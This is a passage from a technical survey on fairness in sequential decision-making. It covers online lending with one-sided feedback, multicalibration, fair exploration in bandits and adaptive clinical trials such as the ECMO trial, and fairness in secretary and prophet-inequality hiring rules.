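The lender therefore refuses all 1,000 of A's early repayers and a quarter of its 1,000 later ones, which makes 1,250 of 2,000. It refuses 500 of B's 2,000 repayers. The false negative rate is 62.5% for A and 25% for B, although the lender ignored group membership and made exactly as many errors as the scorer. The whole gap comes from timing, because half of A's repayers applied while the lender was refusing everyone and none of B's did.

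Using group membership does not solve the problem in general. The paper's second theorem considers a lender that may treat the groups differently, and it lets outcomes depend on the lender's current probabilities. One predictor accepts everyone and the other refuses everyone. During roughly the first 1% of the stream, everyone from B would default, and a person from A would repay only if the lender gives her less than about a 1% chance of a loan. Refusing people from A is always right until their chance of a loan falls that low, so the lender must lower it to keep its regret low. The only people from A who would repay are then almost always refused, and A's false negative rate is about 99%.

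For the rest of the stream, everyone from B would repay and everyone from A would default. Accepting everyone is now wrong only for A, so a lender with low regret cannot refuse too many people from B. If A makes up 10% of arrivals, B's false negative rate is at most about 56%, so the gap between the two groups' rates is at least 43 percentage points. This minimum gap shrinks to about one point when A makes up 49% of arrivals, and the case of equally sized groups remains open.

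### Equal error rates through separate learners

The lender can achieve *equalized error rates*, which count wrongful refusals and bad loans together, by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. This works if every predictor has the same overall error rate in each group.

On the 8,000 applicants, A's copy soon settles on the scorer and makes about 1,000 errors. B's copy follows the refuser through the first half without an error, while the scorer makes 500. When B's repayers start to arrive, the refuser is wrong every time, but its record stays better than the scorer's for another 667 people. The copy makes 667 errors before it switches and 333 afterwards, again 1,000 in total. Both groups have an error rate of 25%. (The false negative rates are still unequal, at 25% for A and 50% for B.)

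This works because multiplicative weights does hardly better than the best single predictor, as well as hardly worse. If L* is the number of errors the best predictor makes in a group, the lender's expected errors there, L, satisfy

(1 − 4η)L* ≤ L ≤ (1 + η)L* + (ln d)/η

The best predictor's error rate is the same in both groups, so the lender's error rates for the two groups must be close too. With two predictors, the gap is provably at most 5 percentage points once each group has about 10,000 members.

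An algorithm that adapts faster would lose this property. On the same stream, it could switch to the scorer as soon as B's repayers appeared. B would then have 500 errors instead of 1,000, for an error rate of 12.5%, while A's would still be 25%. The paper proves that any algorithm that competes with the best sequence of predictors, allowing a change along the way, can produce a gap of close to 50 percentage points between the groups' error rates. In its example, the adversary makes whichever predictor the lender favours wrong while A's members arrive, then gives B two long blocks in which one predictor is always right.

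Sharing one copy between the groups also fails. Suppose A and B arrive in alternating blocks of 2,000, starting with A. The first predictor is always right in blocks one and four, and the second is always right in blocks two and three. The lender learns to follow the first predictor on A and keeps following it while it fails on B. The two predictors then have equal records, so the lender quickly learns to follow the second on the next block of A, and keeps following it while it fails on B. Each predictor is wrong half the time in each group, but nearly all the lender's errors fall on B.

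Equal error rates are also a weak form of fairness. If half of each group is qualified, a college that admits all of one group and none of the other is wrong about 50% of the people in each. In the loan example, the error rates are equal only because B's copy learns slowly, which causes 500 avoidable errors for B and doesn't benefit A.

### Overlapping groups

In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2019) argue that when people want accurate decisions, as patients do, a group's aim is to be predicted well, not to be equal with another group. On this view, a hospital that has too little data to treat a minority well should not treat the majority worse for that reason. They require low regret within each group, meaning that the decision-maker should do about as well on each group as the best predictor for that group.

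But people belong to several groups at once, and the best predictor for women may not be the best for people over 60. Using a separate learner for every combination of groups would work, but ten groups could require 1,024 learners.

Blum and Lykouris use *sleeping experts*, predictors that are active in some rounds and abstain in others. They make a copy of each predictor for each group, and the copy is active only when a member of that group arrives. The algorithm chooses among the active copies and, over the rounds when any given copy is active, makes few more errors than that copy. A group with T_g members therefore has regret (extra errors compared with its best predictor) of at most order √(T_g ln N), where N is the number of copies. Relative to group size, this guarantee is much weaker for small groups. With 100 copies and ignoring constants, the bound is about 215 extra errors for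 a group of 10,000 (2% of members) and 21 for a group of 100 (21%).

One-sided feedback makes the bounds worse. Blum and Lykouris give three methods that collect outcomes in randomly chosen rounds. With ten groups, a million arrivals and a group of 10,000 people, their bounds for that group are about 4,700, 1,000 and 10,000 errors, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second bound grows with the whole population, so it becomes useless for very small groups. The other two depend on the group's own size but grow with the number of groups.

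The choice of what to count matters even with a complete dataset. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each and share 20 of them. Half of the shared members would repay, but nobody can predict which. A's other 80 members would all repay, and B's would all default. If each group wants a low average of its false positive and false negative rates, A wants the lender to refuse the shared 20, and B wants it to accept them. Either policy gives the group that prefers it an average of 5.6%. But A's only defaulters and B's only repayers are among the shared 20. If the lender accepts them with probability p, A's false positive rate is p and B's false negative rate is at least 1 − p, so one group's average is at least 25%. Counting all errors equally removes the conflict, because a wrong decision about a shared member then counts the same for both groups.

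A group may also gain by withholding a good predictor. In another of Blum and Lykouris's examples, a general predictor is always wrong about half the population and always right about the rest. The first half has its own predictor, which is wrong 20% of the time, and a third predictor is wrong 20% of the time about everyone. The lender's error rate is about 10% if the population as a whole withholds the third predictor. Offering it raises the rate to at least 15%, because a standard sleeping-experts algorithm evaluates the general predictor on its whole record and stops using it even for the half it always gets right.

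The original method needs a separate copy of every rule for each group, which is impractical for a class as large as all linear models. In *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023) instead train one learner per group and use sleeping experts to choose among the learners. In tests on medical costs, with overlapping groups defined by age, sex, smoking and body mass index, the method had lower regret in every group than a single regression trained on everyone. In some groups it also beat the best linear model fitted to that group in hindsight, because it could combine several models for people in more than one group.

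### Equal acceptance rates in every round

The impossibility result for equalized odds does not apply to demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Acceptance rates depend only on the policy and the people it covers, whereas false negative rates also depend on who would repay, which an adversary can decide after the lender commits to a policy. Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Fairness with Exponential Weights*, use this difference to guarantee exact parity in every round for any sequence of arrivals and outcomes, provided the lender knows the make-up of a reference population.

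One algorithm runs a learner for each group and then corrects the learners' acceptance probabilities. Suppose the learners would accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the reference population. The algorithm changes an acceptance probability p to (p + 0.1)/1.4 in group A and (p + 0.3)/1.4 in group B, which makes both averages 50%. An applicant's 90% chance of acceptance becomes 71% if she is from A and 86% if she is from B. The algorithm also penalises the learners for the gap between their acceptance rates, so later corrections tend to be smaller.

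The algorithm needs only bandit feedback. With two groups, two decisions and 100 kinds of applicant, its regret relative to the best fixed policy that satisfies parity is about 17,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. This figure excludes any profit lost by requiring parity.

Even with parity in the reference population, acceptance rates can differ between groups among the people who actually apply. If the strongest members of A and the weakest members of B apply, the lender will accept A at a higher rate. Pasteris and colleagues can instead use everyone who has arrived so far as the reference population, but this is meaningful only if the same kinds of people keep arriving.

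### Forecasts that mean the same thing in every group

A lender may want reliable probabilities instead of equal decisions. A forecast is *calibrated* if, among the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% repay. Suppose it gives 80% to 500 people from each of two groups, and 90% of one group and 70% of the other repay. The forecast is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If pₜ is the forecast in round t, yₜ is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not, and g(xₜ) is 1 if she belongs to group g and 0 if not, the multicalibration error is

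max over g of Σᵥ | Σ_{t: pₜ = v} g(xₜ)(yₜ − v) |

For each group, we add up the absolute differences between actual and expected repayments over all forecast values v. The error is the largest of these totals, which is 500 × 0.1 = 50 in the example.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the long-standing error rate of T^(2/3) for arbitrary sequences of T people. A forecaster that rounds each person's true probability to one of m values has two sources of error. Rounding adds up to about T/m, and random variation adds about √(T/m) at each value, or √(mT) in total. Increasing m reduces the rounding error but increases the error from random variation. For a million people, the two terms are equal at m = 100, where each is 10,000, an average error of one percentage point.

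The best rates known by late 2026, ignoring constants and logarithms, are:

| Setting | Total error | For a million people |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, fixed population | √T | 1,000 |
| No groups, J stable periods | √(JT) | 2,000 if J = 4 |
| No groups, any order | between T^0.544 and T^0.663 | 1,800 to 9,500 |
| A list of groups that grows with T, any order | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the upper figure for calibration without groups. Dagan and colleagues had shown in 2025 that T^(2/3) could be improved, but not by how much. Dai and Fishelson's proof does not provide an efficient forecaster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) provides one that improves on T^(2/3) by an unspecified amount.

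"Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration" proves that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for multicalibration in general. But for a short, fixed list of groups defined by personal features, a lender can match the rate achievable without groups by running a separate forecaster for each combination of groups. Three groups can force the T^(2/3) rate, but only if membership may depend on the forecast, as in "people whose chances the lender overestimates".

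*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the rates in the table for stable populations and still guarantees a rate of T^(2/3) in the worst case. The algorithm starts with one wide interval of possible forecasts and splits an interval in two only after using it so often that rounding adds more error than chance does. If everyone's true probability is similar, it needs only a few forecast values.

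The problem is much harder with more than two outcomes. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-case rate of T^(n/(n+1)) for T people and n outcomes. For a million people and ten outcomes, that is about 285,000, which is too large to be very useful. If each person's probabilities are a mixture of the same two patterns, the paper's algorithm reduces the figure to about 21,500, even when the patterns aren't known in advance.

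All these methods require everyone's outcome, so a lender that never learns the outcomes of refused applicants cannot use them directly. Multicalibration also lets the lender set any cutoff, and the same cutoff can produce very different acceptance and error rates in groups with different risks.

### How closely real streams resemble the worst case

In the example with 8,000 loans, a single change in conditions that affects one group more than the other is enough to produce the gap, as when a factory that employs mostly people from B reopens. It does not require an opponent who reacts to the lender. The size of the gap depends on when B's repayers arrive and how accurate the scorer is. If 500 of B's 2,000 repayers had come in the first half, the refuser would have made 1,500 errors there and the scorer 1,000. The lender would have followed the scorer almost from the start, and both false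 negative rates would have been about 25%. If the scorer had also been wrong 40% of the time, the refuser would still have made fewer errors in the first half, and multiplicative weights would have produced false negative rates of roughly 73% for A and 60% for B.

The theorem about lenders that use group membership is further from ordinary lending. It requires that people from A would repay only when the lender is almost certain to refuse them, and its proof guarantees only about one such repayer per 10,000 members of A. Fraudsters who study a lender's rules might behave somewhat like this, but most applicants don't know their chances of approval or change their finances in response to them.

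Multicalibration is hard even when people arrive in a predictable order. In the hard cases in "Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration", people arrive in a regular cycle, outcomes are independent, and the forecaster can see their true probabilities. The difficulty comes from having many different true probabilities, combined with groups defined so that forecasts far from those probabilities raise the error, and it would remain even if the population were stable.

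Acharya and colleagues tested their method on unfavourable orders by sorting the medical records from youngest to oldest and artificial data by group. The method still had lower regret in each group than a single regression. These experiments measured accuracy with full feedback, so they do not show how often a change in who arrives would make false negative rates unequal.

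## Sharing the cost of learning among the people who arrive

A hospital comparing two treatments sees only the outcome of the treatment each patient receives (bandit feedback), so some patients must get the worse treatment before anyone knows that it is worse. In bandit terms, each patient is a round and each treatment is an arm. Fairness concerns which patients get the worse treatment so that others can benefit from what the hospital learns.

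### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which lets the lungs rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe a randomised trial of ECMO at the University of Michigan, in newborns whose lungs were failing. They expected about 90% of these infants to survive with ECMO and 10% with conventional treatment, and they did not want to withhold ECMO from every second infant. Their rule let each result change the odds for the next infant:

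1. An urn starts with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each infant, the trial draws a ball at random, puts it back and gives the matching treatment.
3. If the infant survives, the trial adds a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, it adds a ball for the other one.
4. Once the trial has added ten balls of one kind, the draws stop and every later infant gets that treatment.

The first infant drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived, as did two more who got ECMO without a draw. In total, all 11 infants who got ECMO survived, and the only infant who got conventional treatment died.

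The design made such a lopsided trial likely. If every infant on ECMO survives and every other infant dies, this urn assigns at most one of the first ten infants to conventional treatment 36% of the time. Starting with three balls of each kind would have reduced that to 13%, and Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three.

One death is little evidence of how infants do on conventional treatment, and *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that critics considered the infant who died the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its infants survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. The trial also counted infants as survivors once they left hospital, but three of those 11 later died. Results that arrive quickly enough to update the urn can miss later harm. Consent was also controversial,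 because the doctors asked parents for it only after the urn had assigned their infant to ECMO.

Ware and his colleagues in Boston then ran a second trial. They assigned infants to the two treatments in equal numbers until four had died in one group, and then gave all later infants the other treatment. In the first phase, six of ten infants survived on conventional treatment and all nine survived on ECMO. In the second, 19 of 20 survived on ECMO. The statistician Donald Berry objected, in a comment printed with Ware's article, that the evidence for ECMO was already ample and that assigning more infants to conventional treatment was unethical. A later review, *Ethics in extracorporeal life support*, reports that trials in newborns show a significant advantage for such machines. But the second trial also gave doctors a reason to distrust old records. At the Boston hospitals, 11 of 13 similar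 infants had died in 1982 and 1983, compared with four of the ten who received conventional treatment in the trial.

### Is it fairer to change the odds during a trial?

The case for adapting is that it helps the patients in the trial. Under the Michigan doctors' planning figures, the first infant had a 50% chance of survival and the tenth had a 76% chance. The expected number of survivors among the first ten infants was 6.9 with the urn, compared with five under equal randomisation. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* reports that William Thompson, who originated bandit problems, worried about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment.

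Sim (2019) argues in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that adapting only partly answers this worry. By the same planning figures, the tenth infant still had a 17% chance of getting the treatment that the doctors had increasing reason to reject. Sim cites the statistician Richard Royall, who held that if the evidence is strong enough to lower a patient's chance of a treatment, the doctor should not give her that treatment at all. One reply is that doctors disagree, and as long as each treatment still has experts who would choose it, a patient assigned at random gets a treatment that a competent doctor would be willing to give, whatever the odds.

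An adaptive trial may also fail to reduce the number of people who get the worse treatment, because it often needs more patients to reach an equally reliable result. If a trial that splits patients equally between two treatments needs 100 patients, 50 get the worse one. An adaptive trial that gives 30% of its patients the worse treatment exposes fewer people to it only if the trial needs fewer than 167 patients.

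Patients who arrive early get little or no benefit from adapting, and Sim points out that the sickest patients cannot wait for better odds. This objection is weaker than it looks if the alternative is a trial of the same size with equal allocation, because the first infant has a 50% chance of getting each treatment in both trials. It is stronger if adapting makes the trial longer.

If later patients are healthier than earlier ones, and the trial has moved most of them to one treatment, that treatment looks better than it is. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe simulations of two equally good treatments in a trial of 100 patients. When success rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, trials using one rule designed to benefit patients wrongly found a difference almost 25% of the time, up from 5% with no change.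 Rules that protect the size of the comparison group were much less affected.

Robertson and colleagues think the right trial design depends on how many people have the disease. Nearly everyone who would benefit from a reliable answer about a common heart condition is outside the trial. But a trial for a rare childhood cancer may include a large share of all patients, so the treatment participants receive during it matters more.

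### When one group does the exploring for another

Even when a trial keeps total losses low, those losses can fall on one group. Baek and Farias study this with two groups that arrive equally often and three treatments. Suppose the treatments have average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Group A can take the first or the second, perhaps because the third is unsafe for its members, and group B can take the first or the third. The first treatment is the worse choice for both groups, but nobody knows this at the start. Each patient who receives it instead of the better option loses an average reward of 0.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

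For simplicity, suppose that only the first treatment's average is unknown. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, a learner that does well whatever the true averages are must, in the long run, try a worse treatment about 2 ln T/Δ² times, where Δ is its gap from the best treatment. Group A needs 50 ln T trials to rule out the first treatment, because 0.3 is hard to tell from 0.5. Group B needs only 5.6 ln T. A's trials therefore give B more than enough data, and the plan that loses the least total reward is for A to do all of them.

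An ordinary UCB algorithm produces this plan without modification. The first treatment's score rises slowly while nobody tries it. As soon as the score passes 0.5, the next patient from A gets that treatment and the score falls again, so it almost never reaches the 0.9 at which a patient from B would get it.

Baek and Farias prove that this holds in general. If one group's best available treatment is worse than every other group's, then any policy with the lowest possible total regret leaves that group no better off in the long run than if it had learned only from its own data.

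### Bargaining over the burden

To divide the exploring more fairly, Baek and Farias use John Nash's theory of bargaining from 1950. Each group's gain is the regret it saves compared with learning alone. Nash showed that only one way of choosing among the possible outcomes meets four conditions:

- No other outcome is better for one group and at least as good for the rest.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
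- Changing the units in which a group measures its gain makes no difference.
- Removing outcomes that nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

The method is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. If B does a share s of the trials, A saves 10s and B saves 3.33 − 30s, both in multiples of ln T. The product is largest when s is 1/18, or about 5.6%:

| Regret, in multiples of ln T | Group A | Group B | Total |
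|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 10 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Lowest total regret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash solution | 9.4 | 1.7 | 11.1 |

Under the Nash solution, B gives up half of its saving in regret, and A still does most of the exploring. The solution shifts only a little of the exploring to B because each unit of regret that A avoids adds three units to B's. Shifting any more would cut B's saving by a larger percentage than it would raise A's.

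The policy that attains this solution, PF-UCB, recalculates the target shares in every round from its current estimates. It lists the arms that have the highest UCB score for at least one group. An arriving patient gets an arm from this list that her group can take and has tried less than the target share. If there is no such arm, she gets the treatment that has done best so far.

Baek and Farias define the *price of fairness* as the fraction of the total saving that the fair policy gives up. In the example, sharing data can save 3.33 in total and the Nash solution saves 2.22, so the price is a third. For G groups they prove that

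price of fairness ≤ 1 − r(2√G − 1)/G

where r compares the most that each group could save without leaving another worse off than alone. It is the smallest of these amounts divided by the largest. If all groups could save equally, r is 1 and the price is at most 44% for nine groups and 81% for 100. In randomly generated problems, the price was usually far lower, with a median of 7% for three groups and 1.5% for 50. In problems built to be difficult, the medians were 33% and 52%.

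They also calculated what would happen with warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can vary tenfold between patients. They fitted a linear model to records of 5,700 patients, treated it as the truth, and compared policies that choose among low, medium and high doses. For three racial groups, which they label A, B and C, the long-run regret in multiples of ln T was:

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash solution |
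|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Minimising total regret puts 90% of the burden on group C. The Nash solution more than triples C's saving, from 7.6 to 24.6, and raises total regret by only 1%. Group B takes on most of the burden removed from C. When Baek and Farias grouped patients by age instead, the saving for those under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, the saving for older patients fell from 54.9 to 48.7, and total regret rose by about 2%. These figures describe a fitted model over a very long run. They show that the burden can be badly uneven on realistic data, but they don't show how a real trial would go.

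Group size does not appear in these formulas, because the regret of a group that learns alone grows with ln T whether the group makes up 10% or 90% of patients. Two groups with the same treatments and the same gaps would therefore split the exploring equally, even if one had nine times as many members. Each member of the smaller group would then bear nine times as much of the exploring as each member of the larger one. The method also starts from the condition that group A cannot have the best treatment. Baek and Farias regard this restriction as a separate problem, since it would remain even if everyone knew how well each treatment worked.

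### Making the worst-off group's regret as small as possible

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. Its algorithm, Col-UCB, keeps a list of arms that might still be best for some group. In each round it solves a linear program that spreads trials of these arms as widely as possible while limiting what any one group loses. In the worst case, the largest group regret is within a factor of order log² T of the best possible.

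How much this helps depends on how much the groups' arms overlap. If no two groups have an arm in common, sharing data doesn't help, and the largest regret is of order √(KT), where K is the number of arms open to the largest group. If G groups share all K arms, it falls to √(KT/G). With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and 25 groups, that is 63 instead of 316, ignoring constants. With partial overlap, the benefit depends on whether enough groups share the arms that are close to some group's best.

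The min-max aim can leave a well-placed group with far more regret than bargaining does. In the example with rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, B would do a quarter of the trials, and each group's regret would be 7.5 ln T. That is more than twice B's regret if it learned alone, and the total of 15 ln T is higher than if the groups had never shared data. B would have good reason to leave. Nash bargaining prevents this because no group can end up worse off than it would be alone.

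### When another group's presence does harm

A group can lose from shared data even when nobody asks it to explore for others. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example based on driving directions, in which two bridges are almost equally fast. The majority can use only the first bridge. Some of the minority can use only the second, and the rest of the minority can use either.

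When the minority drives alone, the system collects plenty of data on the second bridge. The first bridge then has the larger UCB bonus, so the system sends the drivers who have a choice over it. When the majority joins, the first bridge has more data, and the system sends those drivers over the second instead. If the second bridge is slightly slower, the majority's presence raises the minority's regret from a constant to order √T. If the first is slower, the majority's presence lowers the minority's regret by as much. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the minority's two results, with the majority and without it.

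Baek and Farias reply that the example depends on choosing the bridges to fit the horizon. For any fixed pair of bridges, the system eventually learns which is faster, and in the long run the harm is negligible next to ln T. This is correct, but a trial has a fixed number of patients and may end before the harm becomes negligible. The better reason not to worry much is that the harm to each driver is small. A total of √T spread over a fixed share of T drivers is about 1/√T each, or 0.01 when T is 10,000.

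Raghavan and colleagues also show when exploration is unnecessary. A *greedy* algorithm always picks what looks best now, so it never gives anyone a worse option for the sake of later arrivals. It can get stuck on a bad option, unless people and options vary enough that ordinary decisions produce the data exploration would have. If every feature of every option includes some random variation, the greedy algorithm does about as well as any other, up to logarithmic factors. Its regret is at most of order T^(1/3), where T is the number of people. For a million people, T^(1/3) is 100, while √T is 1,000. The majority's harm to the minority also almost disappears. The proof assumes that a single linear formula predicts everyone's reward, and that the system updates it in batches.

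### Measuring what each person can expect

Dividing the burden between groups does not protect the first patient in a group from doing worse than the thousandth. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) therefore seeks fairness between individual rounds. Let mₜ be the reward that the person in round t can expect before any random draws. The *p-mean* of these expectations is

M_p = ((m₁^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

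For p = 0 the formula does not work, and the p-mean is the geometric mean, (m₁ × … × m_T)^(1/T). Suppose 10 of 100 patients expect 0.1 and the other 90 expect 0.9:

| p | p-mean | Shortfall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At p = 1 the p-mean is the ordinary average, so a large gain for one person can make up for another's loss. For any p below 1, moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the p-mean, as *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) explains. As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the reward of the worst-off person.

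The *p-mean regret* is the best arm's average reward minus the p-mean, so it measures a shortfall per person rather than a total like the regrets above. At p = 0 the p-mean is the geometric mean, and the regret is called *Nash regret* because Nash's bargaining solution also multiplies what people get. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an algorithm for k arms with Nash regret of order √(k log T/T). With ten drugs and 10,000 patients, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Ordinary average regret cannot in general be below order √(k/T), or about 0.03 in this example, so giving more weight to the worse-off adds only a logarithmic factor. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) extended the analysis to other values of p.

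If a hospital tries ten drugs on its early patients in a fixed order and one drug is useless, the patient who gets it has an expected benefit of zero, which makes the geometric mean of all patients' expected benefits zero. Choosing drugs at random avoids this because each patient then has at least a one-in-ten chance of getting the best drug.

### The price of strict fairness

With negative p, even a one-in-ten chance is expensive. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, write q for −p and settle how the unavoidable regret depends on the number of arms. For q up to 1, it is of order √(k/T), as for ordinary regret. For q above 1, it is of order √(k^q/T). With ten arms, a million people and noise of standard deviation 1, the rates are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

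| q | Unavoidable regret | Best earlier guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The proof that no learner can do better uses k arms, only one of which is good. At first the learner can pick the good arm with probability at most 1/k, so each person expects 1/k of the best reward. Each person therefore adds about k^q to the sum inside the p-mean, whereas a person given the best arm would add 1. The learner gains information only when it picks the good arm. Raising the probability of picking it even to 2/k takes a number of rounds that does not shrink as k grows, and each person who arrives in those rounds adds a term of order k^q.

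The earlier algorithm did worse because it tried all the arms equally often, so each person's chance of getting the best arm stayed at 1/k until these trials ended. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-HARE, puts the arms in a random order and tries the arm in place r with a frequency proportional to 1/r. With ten arms, the first gets about 34% of these trials and the last about 3%, so the algorithm learns about a few arms quickly. Because the order is random, the best arm is among the first r with probability r/k, and each new arrival's expected reward therefore rises steadily.

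UCB-HARE also looks for an *anchor*, an arm whose confidence interval lies entirely above zero. Once it finds one, it handles people in pairs and tosses a coin to decide who gets the anchor and who gets the arm due for a trial. Each person in a pair therefore has an even chance of getting the safer arm. When the algorithm has enough data on every arm, it switches to ordinary UCB. In simulations, UCB-HARE did better than methods that explore uniformly, and its advantage grew with q.

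All these results assume that no arm has a negative average reward. That is reasonable if earlier tests have removed harmful drugs, but it excludes trials in which a treatment might do more harm than good. The shortfall also depends on where the reward scale sets zero. If the hospital adds 1 to every reward in the example with 100 patients, the shortfall at p = −1 drops from 0.40 to 0.13, though nobody's treatment has changed. Unlike the chance of survival, a score for pain or quality of life may have no natural zero.

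The measure also depends only on each patient's expected outcome. Suppose one drug cures 90% of patients and another cures 10%. If a hospital gives the better drug to patients with surnames from A to M and the worse one to the rest, and each group contains half the patients, the p-mean at p = −1 is 0.18. If the hospital tosses a coin for each patient instead, every patient has a 50% chance of being cured and the p-mean is 0.5 for every p. About half the patients get the worse drug either way. UCB-HARE's guarantee also concerns expected outcomes before the random order is drawn, and if the best arm happens to come last in that order, many early patients will do badly.

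## Filling a limited number of places when refusals are final

A job or a subsidised flat can go to only one person, so each acceptance lowers the chances of everyone who comes later. When a person arrives therefore matters, even if the decision-maker can judge each person's quality perfectly on sight. In a drug trial, by contrast, giving one patient the better treatment does not stop the next patient from getting it.

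### The secretary problem

In the *secretary problem*, an employer with one vacancy interviews n candidates in random order. After each interview, the employer knows how the candidate ranks among those seen so far, but nothing about those still to come. It must hire or refuse her at once, and cannot later hire anyone it has refused. The aim is to maximise the probability of hiring the best of the n candidates.

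The optimal rule is to refuse the first r candidates and then hire the next one who beats everyone before her, where r is the smallest number for which

1/(r + 1) + 1/(r + 2) + … + 1/(n − 1) ≤ 1

For 100 candidates, r is 37, and the employer hires the best one 37% of the time. As n grows, both r/n and the probability of success approach 1/e, or about 0.368.

The first 37 candidates serve only to set a standard, and none of them can be hired. If the best person in the whole pool is among them, the employer hires nobody. The 38th candidate gets the job 2.6% of the time. That chance falls steadily to 0.4% for the 100th, who gets the job only if the job is still open and she is the best of all.

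### The same chance for every position

Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Secretary Problems via Linear Programming*, look for the best rule that gives every position in the order the same chance of the job. Let pᵢ be the probability that the employer hires the i-th candidate, and fᵢ the probability that it hires her if she is the best of all. Every rule must satisfy two limits:

- fᵢ ≤ i × pᵢ, because the i-th candidate is the best so far only one time in i.
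- fᵢ ≤ 1 − (p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁), because the job must still be open.

The probability of hiring the best candidate is at least the average of the fᵢ, and for any numbers within these limits, some hiring rule achieves them. Finding the best rule is therefore a linear program. Treating positions equally adds only the constraint that all the pᵢ are the same.

If each of n candidates has the same probability c/n of being hired, and n is large, the highest possible probability of hiring the best candidate is 1 − c/2 − 1/(4c). This peaks at 1 − 1/√2, or 29.3%, when c = 1/√2, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary rule. With 100 candidates, each then has a 0.7% chance of getting the job, and the employer hires someone 71% of the time. If the employer must always hire someone, c is 1 and the probability of hiring the best candidate falls to 25%.

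To keep the positions equal, the employer becomes less demanding as it goes. If the job is still open, the 50th candidate has a 54% chance of getting it if she is the best so far. The 100th is certain to get it if she ranks first or second so far, and has a 36% chance if she ranks third.

A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, requires only that arriving later never improve a candidate's chance of being chosen. Under the ordinary rule, early candidates have a reason to delay, and if they do, the order is no longer random. The weaker condition removes that reason. The best rule that meets it succeeds 30.3% of the time, so requiring equal chances at every position lowers the success rate by only about one percentage point more.

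However, the equal-chance rule gives every position the same chance only on average over strong and weak candidates. With 100 candidates, the best person in the pool gets the job 0.7% of the time if she comes first, 50% if she comes 71st and 30% if she comes last. Equal average chances across positions give her little reason to be satisfied.

### Fairness to a candidate of a given quality

To protect an individual candidate, a rule has to compare her with others of the same quality. *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) does this in a model where the employer knows more in advance. Each candidate i has a value Xᵢ, and the values are independent. Before the interviews, the employer knows only the probability of each possible value. It sees a candidate's actual value at her interview.

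A *prophet inequality* compares the employer with a prophet who sees all the values before choosing. The classic result is that, whatever order people arrive in, the employer can hire someone worth on average at least half as much as the prophet's choice by taking the first person whose value is at least half the expected highest value.

No rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's average. Suppose the first candidate is certain to be worth 1, and the second has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The employer gets 1 on average whichever it chooses. The prophet takes the second candidate when she is worth 100 and the first otherwise, which gives 1.99 on average.

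Arsenis and Kleinberg define two conditions:

- **Identity-independent fairness:** for a given order, Pr(i gets the job | Xᵢ = x) = p(x) for every candidate i. Two candidates with the same value have the same chance.
- **Time-independent fairness:** Pr(i gets the job | Xᵢ = x) = p(i, x) in every order. A candidate with a given value has the same chance whenever she comes.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose an employer tosses a coin to choose between Ana and Beth if Ana comes first, but hires nobody if Beth comes first. The two candidates always have the same chance as each other, but that chance depends on the order. If the employer instead always hires Ana, the order makes no difference, but Ana has a better chance than Beth. Hiring nobody or picking a name at random before the interviews would satisfy both conditions.

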